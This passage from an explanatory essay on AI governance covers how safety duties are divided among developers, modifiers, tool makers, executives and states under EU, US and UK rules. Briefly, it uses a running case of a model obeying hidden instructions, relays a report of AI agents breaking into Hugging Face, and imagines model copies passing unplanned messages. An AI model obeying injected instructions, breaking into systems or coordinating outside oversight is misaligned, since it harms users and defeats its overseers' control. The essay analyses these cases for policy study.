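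Firms that think a model provider has not met its duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity can complain through a channel the European Commission has opened, reports Gao Ya (2026), a journalist at the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Enforcement of the duties on high-risk systems depends largely on national authorities, and Gao writes that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point.

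The Act would cover only part of the invoice case. An assistant that pays a bank's invoices doesn't obviously belong to any of the eight high-risk areas, so the software firm and the bank would probably owe few safety duties under the Act. But the developer had to explain the model's limitations to the software firm, and it knew that the model obeyed hidden instructions, so its silence may have breached the Act. The Act itself doesn't let the bank or its customers sue over that, so they would need a claim under some other law.

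### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Many companies train a model further on their own data before using it. The Act doesn't specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. The European Commission says it does so only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

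Suppose the developer trained the original model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it above the threshold for systemic risk. A company that modifies the model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of that amount, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that uses 1 × 10²⁵, a sixth of the original amount, does not become a provider. One that uses 2.4 × 10²⁵, or 40%, becomes a provider and must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the risks.

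If the modifying company can't be expected to know how much computing power the original model took and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

| Operations used to modify the model | Share of original training | Provider if the original figure is known? (limit 2 × 10²⁵) | Provider if it is not known? (limit 3.3 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
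| 1 × 10²⁵ | 17% | No | Yes |
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes | Yes |

So the company making the smaller change would owe the full systemic-risk duties only if the developer kept its figure secret. This gives companies a good reason to ask for the figure, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a party's duties depend on what it knows, because the company that knows less about the original model owes more.

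The indicator also measures how much training a company did, regardless of its purpose. The smaller modification uses 100 times the computing power needed for a new model to count as general-purpose, but a far smaller one might remove the model's safeguards, which is the problem Hilbert raises about customers. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still find that removing safeguards had significantly changed the systemic risk. However, the Commission says in its FAQ that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and gives exceeding one third as the test. A company that removed safeguards using less computing power than that could reasonably think it wasn't covered.

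The Commission says control of the weights could be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. The developer may keep that control when a customer retrains the model through the developer's own online service. A company can also become a model's provider without modifying it. If a developer clearly rules out the use of its model in the EU, and another firm builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider, so the firm would have to document a model it didn't train.

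The European Commission's guidelines, published on 18 July 2025, still appear to be current. The law firm Mayer Brown treated them as current on 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began, and quoted the same 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models. It dated them to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, probably by mistake. The guidelines are not binding. They set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

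The threshold for systemic risk is more likely to change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The threshold dates from 2023, and tens of models were about to pass it. The Commission also uses it to calculate the limit for companies that don't know how much compute was used to train the original model, so a new threshold would change who counts as a provider as well as which models are classified as posing systemic risk.

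### Who the American state laws bind

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that focus on developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it applies its heaviest duties only to those with annual revenue above $500m. The model in the example above would count as posing systemic risk in the EU but fall outside SB 53, because its total is only 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations even with the larger modification added.

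Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, explains that SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to large developers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an independent compliance audit every year from 2028. Several bills in Congress would require audits nationally, but none has passed.

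The reasoning behind SB 53 is partly about knowledge. Ziosi and her co-authors (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describe a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. California's response is to let the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims. The report says that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and it lists which companies to cover among the choices that California still has to make. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

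Gardhouse and colleagues see an advantage in the California and New York laws, which look mainly at who the developer is, because a company's size is easier to establish than an agent's future uses. The EU has to classify each model or system, which is difficult for agents because their risks change with their tools and surroundings. The drawback of the state laws is that they may not cover a small company that builds or deploys a dangerous agent. Revenue shows whether a company can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the company's agent could do.

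These laws also leave most of the supply chain to contracts and common sense. Tam advises businesses that use frontier models to check their contracts with developers for new safety and reporting obligations, limit AI systems' permissions, and make sure they can switch off autonomous functions. A careful bank would take all of these precautions, but whether a bank is legally required to depends on its contracts and on other laws, such as negligence.

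### The makers of agents' tools

An agent can do little without tools, such as a connector that lets it read a company's email or make payments. Other companies often build and maintain these tools. Gardhouse and colleagues found that such companies are neither model providers nor system providers under the EU's AI Act, and so fall outside its core categories. They call this perhaps the "thorniest" form of the many-hands problem for agents.

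Suppose the invoice assistant sends money through another company's payment connector, which has no spending limit unless somebody sets one. The connector's maker could add a default limit once, and every firm that uses the connector would benefit. The maker knows how the connector works and fully controls it, so on the supply-chain view it should have a duty to add the limit, but the Act does not require it to.

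The Act relies mainly on contracts between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The AI Office can draft voluntary model terms for these contracts, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt they will produce the exchange of information and technical help that agents need. A small software firm may have no bargaining power over a supplier with thousands of customers. If the invoice assistant isn't high-risk, even this arrangement may not apply.

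Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat several AI systems as one if together they influence a decision about someone, and that this extends to agents that coordinate their actions. A company therefore can't avoid the high-risk label by splitting its product into harmless-looking parts. But this rule only settles how to classify the combined system, not what the maker of each part owes.

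Some suppliers could reasonably be left out. A payment connector may serve ordinary accounting software as well as agents, and its maker may not know that any agent uses it. A duty on every component would reach many people who could do nothing useful about AI risk. But that argument doesn't apply to companies that advertise their connectors for use by agents. They have chosen that market and can foresee the obvious dangers, so the duty could start with them.

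It is harder to say who should owe a duty when agents from different companies interact. For example, researchers found that pricing algorithms used by German petrol stations had colluded to raise margins. Each company may be able to see only its own system. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information already collected under the Act in the AI Office or another central body, which could then at least notice such interactions.

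### Replacing gaps with overlaps

A list of roles leaves gaps wherever a party doesn't fit one. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, propose that duties should overlap instead. They argue that developing, deploying and using a technology are not separate stages but a process of cooperation, in which nobody has complete control and many parties have some. They want to prevent four kinds of liability gap, by which they mean cases where legal liability doesn't match moral responsibility:

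- Nobody is liable. A drone might make an emergency landing to avoid a passenger plane and damage something on the ground. It did what its maker designed it to do, so product liability may not apply.
- The wrong party is liable, such as a human operator who simply happened to be closest to the accident.
- Several parties are liable, and all of them escape by blaming one another.
- Several areas of law apply, and each party escapes by relying on the one that favours it.

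In their account, a party can be responsible because it was at fault, could have prevented the harm, or benefits from the activity. They expect benefit to become more important as systems grow more autonomous, since no one may be able to foresee or prevent some harms. A company that profits from an AI agent could then owe something even if it made no mistake.

One proposal would change the law in two main ways. It would presume that each party involved is liable unless it proves it owed no duty of care, and it would make more room for partial liability. Under partial liability, someone who can spot a problem but not solve it would have a duty to raise it but not to fix it.

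Partial duties would help clarify the evaluator's position in the invoice case. Under this proposal, the evaluator probably should have warned the software firm and the bank as well as the developer. The presumption would also apply to the maker of the payment connector, even though it is neither a model provider nor a system provider, because the presumption covers anyone involved.

Custers and colleagues also borrow the idea of a fiduciary duty, which requires one party to act in another's best interests, as a trustee must for a beneficiary. A developer whose customers have conflicting interests could not reasonably be held to a strict version of this duty, because telling all of them about a flaw at once would protect the honest ones but also help any attackers among them. Custers and colleagues also describe the duty more mildly, as taking other parties and their vulnerabilities into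 account. A developer could meet that version by fixing the flaw before telling everyone about it, or by warning the customers most at risk.

Proponents concede that the proposal may discourage innovation, may not close every gap, and would leave courts to work out many of the details. The presumption would be hardest on small contributors. A volunteer who wrote a few lines of widely used code might have to pay a lawyer to prove that she owed no duty, and an evaluator might decide that it was safer not to test a model at all. Overlapping duties could also worsen one of the gaps they are meant to close, because each liable party would have more others to blame. The presumption partly counters this, since a company can't clear itself just by accusing another.

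The size of each party's share is also a problem. Suppose a court divides a $1m loss, with the developer owing 70%, the connector's maker 20% and the evaluator 10%. If the connector's maker is bankrupt, the victims go without $200,000. The court could protect them by making each party liable for the whole loss, as Hilbert suggests when contributions can't be separated. But then the evaluator could owe the full $1m because it warned only the developer.

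## The view that duties belong to named people in defined posts

In the invoice case, the developer knew that its model obeyed hidden instructions but warned nobody. Someone at the company must have read the evaluator's report. Perhaps a research manager assumed that the product team would tell customers, while the product team assumed that the lawyers would. Each could truthfully say that warning customers was somebody else's job. People who think safety duties belong to specific posts argue that the company should have decided beforehand whose job it was.

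This view is compatible with the previous two. They determine which company owes a duty, and this one determines who inside the company has to act. (Ministers and regulators hold offices too, but what they owe depends on what the state owes.)

### Role obligations

A role obligation is a duty a person has because of the role they occupy. In the influential paper *Role Obligations* (1994), the philosopher Michael Hardimon argued that institutional roles, such as judge or parent, come with moral requirements. The role's function determines these requirements, and the role itself makes them binding. Most jobs bind only people who have accepted them, but accepting a job means taking on the whole role. A new head of safety, for example, also takes on work that nobody thought to put in her contract.

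On Hardimon's account, a head of safety can fully explain why she has to read the evaluator's report by saying "because I'm head of safety." A. John Simmons disagreed in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996), arguing that an institution's rules create no moral duty by themselves. Any institution, even a secret police force, can define posts and assign tasks to them. People have a moral duty to do what their role requires only if something outside the role justifies it, such as a promise or a general duty not to harm others.

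Simmons seems right about where the duty comes from, but the post still matters. A developer has good reason not to expose strangers to serious harm, however it organises its staff, and creating a post settles which of its thousands of employees must act on that reason. The head of safety has also agreed to do the job, and her colleagues have stopped checking things they expect her to check. Her agreement and their reliance on her are both outside the role in Simmons's sense.

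His objection also limits what a company can demand. If the chief executive tells the head of safety to hide a failed test, she has no obligation to do so, because nothing outside her role supports the instruction.

### Ceva and Ferretti's office accountability

In *Office Accountability*, the political philosophers Ceva and Ferretti (2026) explain how people in connected posts come to have duties to one another. They developed the theory for public institutions, partly in an earlier book on political corruption.

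Ceva and Ferretti's account starts with the mandate of each post, which is a set of tasks and the powers its holder needs to carry them out. One person can't do her job properly unless others do theirs. The institution's purpose, which Ceva and Ferretti call its *raison d'être*, makes these posts parts of one institution.

Because of that dependence, officeholders must answer to one another. Anyone who uses a power of office must be able to show colleagues that her reason for using it fits her mandate, and she can demand the same of them. In the book's main example, Sophia runs a public department and hires Mark because he owes her money and will repay it from his salary. Her reason has nothing to do with her mandate, so she has acted corruptly. She would also fail the test if she hired him out of sympathy for his needy family, since her job is to make the department work. The authors doubt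 that she avoids corruption even if Mark is the only applicant, because their test concerns her reason for hiring him.

The test would be just as strict for a safety officer. Suppose she approves a model to raise the company's share price before she sells her shares. Even if the model turns out to be safe, she has wronged the engineers who took her approval to mean she was satisfied with its safety tests.

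Ceva (2026), in *Institutional Accountability*, distinguishes two forms of accountability. "Answerability" involves oversight, assessment and possible sanctions, much like Bovens's relationship between an actor and a forum. "Addressability" means that people who run an institution together give one another reasons. Addressability is especially useful for preventing harm because a colleague can ask for the reasons for a reckless release the day before it happens, while a court usually hears about it after someone has suffered.

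### Whether a private laboratory has offices in this sense

Much of the theory carries over to an AI company. The person who decides on a release depends on the people who test the model, who in turn depend on the engineers to tell them what has changed since the last version. Each has good reason to ask the others to explain themselves.

The difficulty is the company's purpose. An official may not use her post for private gain because her power belongs to the public, but a company's managers get their power from its owners, who may mainly want profit. If profit is the purpose, a manager who rushes out a risky model to beat a rival can justify the decision to every colleague who asks. Making colleagues answer to one another would then help the company pursue an aim that puts outsiders at risk.

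Some laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI's main business, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. An executive there can't defend a dangerous release by pointing to revenue alone. But under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so a person injured by a model can't challenge how the directors struck it.

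Ceva and Ferretti's theory has a similar weakness even in government, because it makes officials answerable mainly to one another, although the victims of corruption are often members of the public. Simmons's demand for an outside justification helps correct this. If a safety officer's duty rests on the danger to strangers, she owes it to them, even though her colleagues are better placed to notice when she neglects it. So a laboratory can use office accountability to carry out its duties, but its staff can't excuse the company from those duties by accepting one another's reasons.

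### Posts in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU has a detailed plan for such posts in the safety and security chapter of its voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which lists Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake as chairs of its working groups. The chapter covers models with systemic risk. According to the text in *AI Act Documents*, a company that signs it has to divide the work into four responsibilities:

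| Responsibility | Who holds it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, or an independent council or board | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | Managing the risks that come from their own work |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Helping with risk management, checking it and assessing the risks |
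| Assurance | For example, the head of internal audit | Telling the board or independent body whether the precautions are adequate |

The people who create the risk have to manage it, since they can change the model. But they may also want to release the model quickly, so another executive, who has no research or product work to protect, has to monitor them. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to one board member.

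If the developer in the invoice case had organised itself this way, the head of product would have had to deal with the evaluator's report, and the chief risk officer would have had to check that she did. Customers might still have heard nothing, but neither executive could have said that the report was someone else's responsibility.

The code also tries to prevent powerless posts by requiring the board to make sure that people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter as a whole set a minimum standard far beyond industry practice at the time. However, the code requires resources "appropriate" to the risk, which leaves room for argument. It also binds only companies that choose to sign, and Meta refused in July 2025.

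### The White House accord

Meta did sign an American agreement with a similar structure. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text, in which each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

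- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that problems are fixed.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and also makes sure that problems are fixed.

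Three of these layers resemble responsibilities in the EU code. The accord assigns the work to a team, an auditor and a committee, but it makes no individual executive answerable for any of it. If the controls fail, the internal team can say that it reported the problem, and the committee can say that it relied on the team. The committee also faces the conflict Thompson identified between independence and inside knowledge, because outside directors learn most of what they know about a company from the executives they oversee.

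The companies have considerable freedom in how they meet their commitments. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing models. AP reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that some companies had already taken or promised some of the measures. Hindustan Times reports in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

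Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The phrase has meaning on Simmons's account, because a public promise is the kind of outside justification he asks for. The executives made that promise on behalf of their companies, so their successors should inherit it. But without a forum that can question them and impose consequences, the accord creates little accountability in Bovens's sense.

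Dates for some of these steps came two months later. On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission were to head, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines from a White House statement:

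| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 (an aim only) | Have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The weakest wording applies to the board committee, the only layer with authority over the chief executive. Oddly, the deadline for hiring the auditor also falls a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would check against. That order could work well if the auditors help write the standards. But according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards. They may therefore end up writing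 many of the standards they are audited against.

### Senior managers in British finance

Britain has stricter rules for naming responsible people in banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded to this problem of many hands with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019.

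Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities, and each bank keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. A regulator must approve her before she starts. When she leaves, the bank must take reasonable steps to give her successor the information needed to do the job. This should reduce what Bovens calls orphaned decisions, because the responsibility stays with the post.

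If a bank breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, regulators can fine her or ban her from senior posts. They must show that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken those steps, but it changed the law before that requirement took effect. A senior manager therefore owes due diligence, and a failure in her department doesn't automatically make her liable.

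The case of TSB, a British bank, shows how this works in a supply chain. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system that another company had built and ran, and many customers then couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its supplier properly. He couldn't put all the blame on the supplier, because overseeing it was part of his job.

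There is better evidence that the regime clarifies who is responsible for what than that it makes failures less common. In the regulator's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. But firms have some reason to tell a regulator that its rules work, and other reforms were changing banks at the same time. Regulators have rarely fined senior managers under the regime, which could mean that managers have become more careful or that cases are hard to prove. TSB's failure happened two years after the rules took effect.

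A British bank that installed the invoice assistant would need a senior manager responsible for the technology, but the developer that kept quiet about the flaw would not, because it isn't a financial firm. Neither the EU code nor the White House accord fills this gap, since neither lets a public authority approve the people in charge of safety or ban them for neglecting it.

### Scapegoats without power

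Naming a responsible person also gives a company a potential scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes this danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when she takes the blame for an automated system that she barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to take over. They made serious mistakes, but years of relying on automation had left them with little practice at flying in such conditions.

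A head of safety could end up in a similar position. Suppose she has four staff and asks for two more weeks of testing, and the chief executive refuses. The model then causes a serious accident, and the company announces that she has left. The public may conclude that the company has dealt with the problem, while the person who set the release date stays in charge.

The best answer is that she owed only what she had the power to do. If she tested what she could, explained the danger in writing and took it to the board, she did what she owed. The duty to delay the release lay with the chief executive, who had the power to do it. Naming her doesn't clear him, just as one official's fault doesn't clear the others in Thompson's account.

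British law builds in some of this protection by asking what someone in the manager's position could reasonably have done. It also places these duties on senior people, who usually have more control than the operators in Elish's cases. The EU code's rule on resources should help as well, but a well-funded chief risk officer can still lose the argument about a release. None of the code's four responsibilities includes a power to stop one. A laboratory that wants to show that its head of safety is more than a scapegoat could give her that power, or require the board to record its reasons whenever it overrules her. (A post that is vacant, or whose holder has no power at all, raises the further problem of who must step in.)

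### Discretion and fixed mandates

A mandate written in advance can cover only the dangers its writers thought of. Suppose a safety officer's mandate is to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weorpons. She then notices that copies of the model are passing messages to one another in a way nobody planned. If she sticks to her mandate, nobody deals with the danger. If she goes beyond it, the mandate doesn't seem to determine her duties.

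Ceva and Ferretti expect officeholders to use discretion. They think officeholders, by explaining their decisions to one another, help work out principles for their work that supplement the written rules. The safety officer's list is one attempt to set out what the company's purpose requires of her. If a colleague asked why she had ignored the messages, "they weren't on my list" would be a poor reason, given why the company created her post. She should at least report the messages to someone who can investigate.

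The weakness of this answer is that discretion is just as useful to someone who wants to release the model. An executive could argue that the company can make AI safer only if it stays ahead of less careful rivals, so a delay would defeat the company's purpose. The argument has some merit, but colleagues whose shares will rise after the release may accept it too easily.

For that reason, some rules should leave little to judgement. Examples are the EU code's ban on putting the monitoring executive in charge of research or products, and its reporting deadlines. A company has two days to report that its model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, counting from when it learns that its model was involved. Staff still have to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report, but once they decide it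 is, they can delay the report past the deadline only in exceptional circumstances.

### What other employees owe

Most people at an AI company hold none of these posts, though they may be the first to see a danger. An engineer who reads the evaluator's report has no authority to warn the bank on the company's behalf. But she can make sure the executive responsible has seen the report, and she seems to have no good reason not to.

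If a manager tells an employee to delete a failed test result, she should refuse, because deleting it would deceive people who rely on it. It is no excuse that a colleague would probably do it instead, for the reasons Thompson gives about replaceable officials. A duty to resign is harder to establish. If she leaves, she stops contributing to the work, but the company loses someone who objects to what it is doing, and her replacement may say nothing. She clearly has a duty to resign only if staying would mean taking part in serious wrongdoing. She may also have good reason to resign if her departure would draw attention to a danger the company is hiding.

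She could also report the danger to someone outside the company. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed conditions for doing this. An employee may go public if the company's product threatens serious harm, she has told her superior, and she has tried the other internal channels without success. She has a duty to go public only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think going public will prevent the harm.

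These conditions suit a dangerous car better than a frontier model. A company may release a model before it answers a concern raised through internal channels, and publishing the evidence could show attackers how to exploit the flaw. A confidential report to a regulator avoids that exposure and much of the delay, as long as the regulator has the expertise and authority to act.

Reporting can end an employee's career, so how much anyone can reasonably ask of her depends partly on how the law protects her. The EU's whistleblower directive prohibits retaliation against workers who report breaches of certain EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act applies it to breaches of that act. The EU code goes further by covering systemic risks that may not involve a breach, but it lists protection from retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. In that example, a company doesn't fire, demote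 or sue people who give authorities information about such risks, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe the information.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A product engineer who finds the same danger may not be covered. California's general protection for reporting illegal conduct would still apply to her, but a dangerous release may not be illegal. The White House accord's four layers include no protection for employees who speak up.

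Companies can also undermine these protections by trying to identify the person who spoke up. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. They could fine him personally because the rules on senior managers' conduct applied to him.

Protecting people who give warnings doesn't help if those who receive the warnings fail to act. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives wanted faster testing, and the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that is accurate, the employees had met their duty to give notice, and the executives, who could have slowed the testing, had a duty to act on it.

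## The view that the state must carry or assign the duty

The only regulator involved in the invoice case supervised banks. A better-organised developer might have made one executive responsible for warning customers, but nobody outside the company required this or would have noticed if it wasn't done. People who think safety is ultimately the state's duty argue from this gap that a government must either protect people from dangerous AI itself or assign the work to someone else and make sure it gets done.

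### How a general duty becomes somebody's task

If people have a right to safety, the duty not to harm them is easy to assign, because everyone can fulfill it. Other duties require somebody to act, for example by testing a model or cutting off an attacker. In *Mediating Duties* (1988), the philosopher Henry Shue argued that everyone has the duty not to harm, but that people have to divide the duties to act among themselves in some reasonable way.

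Shue gave two reasons for dividing the duty through institutions. Institutions are more efficient than individuals acting separately, and they give individuals some respite, since a person who had to protect every stranger herself would have no time for her own life. A nurse who can't test a frontier model for hidden flaws can still pay taxes towards an agency that does. Shue thought individuals had a duty to help build such institutions where none exist and to help reform those that neglect people's rights.

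Robert Goodin's *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) argues that special duties are a way of distributing general duties among particular people or institutions, which he calls the "assigned responsibility" model. For example, hospital patients do better if each has her own doctor than if every doctor gives every patient a few minutes. The doctor has no deeper moral tie to her own patients than to anyone else's, but the hospital has divided the work and her patients depend on her. Goodin thought states were responsible for their own citizens for much the same reason.

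An agency assigned to oversee AI safety needs staff, access to models and enough authority to act on what it finds. Without these, assigning it the task does not provide for safety, just as a hospital does not provide for a patient by assigning a doctor who has no medicine and no time. Whoever assigns the task must also check that the agency is doing it, because everyone else has stopped doing the task themselves.

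In *Agents of Justice* (2001), the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished primary agents of justice, which can decide how a society puts its principles into practice and can give other bodies powers and tasks, from secondary agents, which contribute mainly by meeting the primary agents' demands. When Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime, it acted as a primary agent, and the banks that obeyed were secondary ones. O'Neill didn't think the line was always firm, because some states are too weak to do their part and some companies are very capable. A frontier developer is an awkward secondary agent, since it often knows better than the state what the state should demand of it. (O'Neill also argued that nobody can claim a right to help until it is clear who must provide it, which matters most when an assignment fails.)

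The state will probably assign most of the prevention, one of the four safety tasks, to developers, because they can change their models. It has a stronger case for handling some of the other three tasks itself, because it can order a company to withdraw a model and can collect warnings that rivals would not share with each other.

### Whether companies owe more than obedience

If the state sets the rules, a company might conclude that it owes nothing beyond following them. Lechterman describes the philosophical background in *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*. Political philosophers have traditionally applied principles of justice and democracy to a society's "basic structure", meaning the way its main institutions combine to shape people's rights and opportunities. On this view, companies have to follow the resulting rules but needn't promote justice themselves. If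 they try to, they may even be privatising a public responsibility.

Others reply that AI is now so involved in economic and political life that these principles should apply directly to the models or to the people who build them. A developer might then have to let the public help decide how it trains a model. Lechterman argues that existing theories of who owes what, most of which long predate widespread AI, need at least major revision.

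This dispute matters less for safety than for fairness or equality. A developer doesn't need a theory of justice to see that it shouldn't hide a dangerous flaw from its customers. The harder question is who may decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a national blackout and a good chance of speeding up medical research. Its engineers may be the best people to estimate both probabilities, but the people who would lose their electricity never authorised them to take that risk.

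OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* largely agrees. The company writes that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules, and that no single laboratory should decide the pace of innovation. That position is reasonable, but it leaves open what a company should do when the government has set no rules. OpenAI still has to decide whether to release its next model, and if it does, it accepts the risk on everyone's behalf.

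### Which American official has the task

*Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, complaining that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong with the most powerful AI systems.

The federal government came closest to creating such a task with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners",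 such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or approval. It bases the designation on cyber abilities, so it might not cover a model that is poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the order sets no minimum wait before public release. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

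The order also recreates the problem of many hands inside the government. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security jointly design the framework and must consult the White House chief of staff, the science adviser, the national cyber director and the commerce secretary. Zvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, had described the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fighting over who should lead. The order settles who is in charge of only one decision, the designation, which belongs to the NSA's director. If a dangerous model reaches the public untested, each department can plausibly blame another, or blame the developer for not volunteering the model for testing.

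The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear who should do some of the technical work. It warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

The White House has kept the framework secret, so it is hard to judge how well it works. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) relays reports that the framework covers only closed models that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions. If the reports are right, the framework leaves out models with downloadable weights, for which testing before release matters most.

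De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the summer of 2026. This shows that the government can stop a model, but that is different from having a duty to consider stopping one. Under a standard clause in Executive Order 14409, nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. If the NSA's director never looked at a dangerous model, people later harmed by the model could not rely on the order to sue.

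### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, chairs it. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members, who run the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's technology work. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

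The task force's main job is to say who should do what. Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reports that the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and on what responsibility the federal government should have for the technology. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) counts from 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would put it at 1 February. Either way, the administration was still working out its answer in December 2026.

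At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists its three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The study is broader than the cyber tests under the executive order, but Stan reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules.

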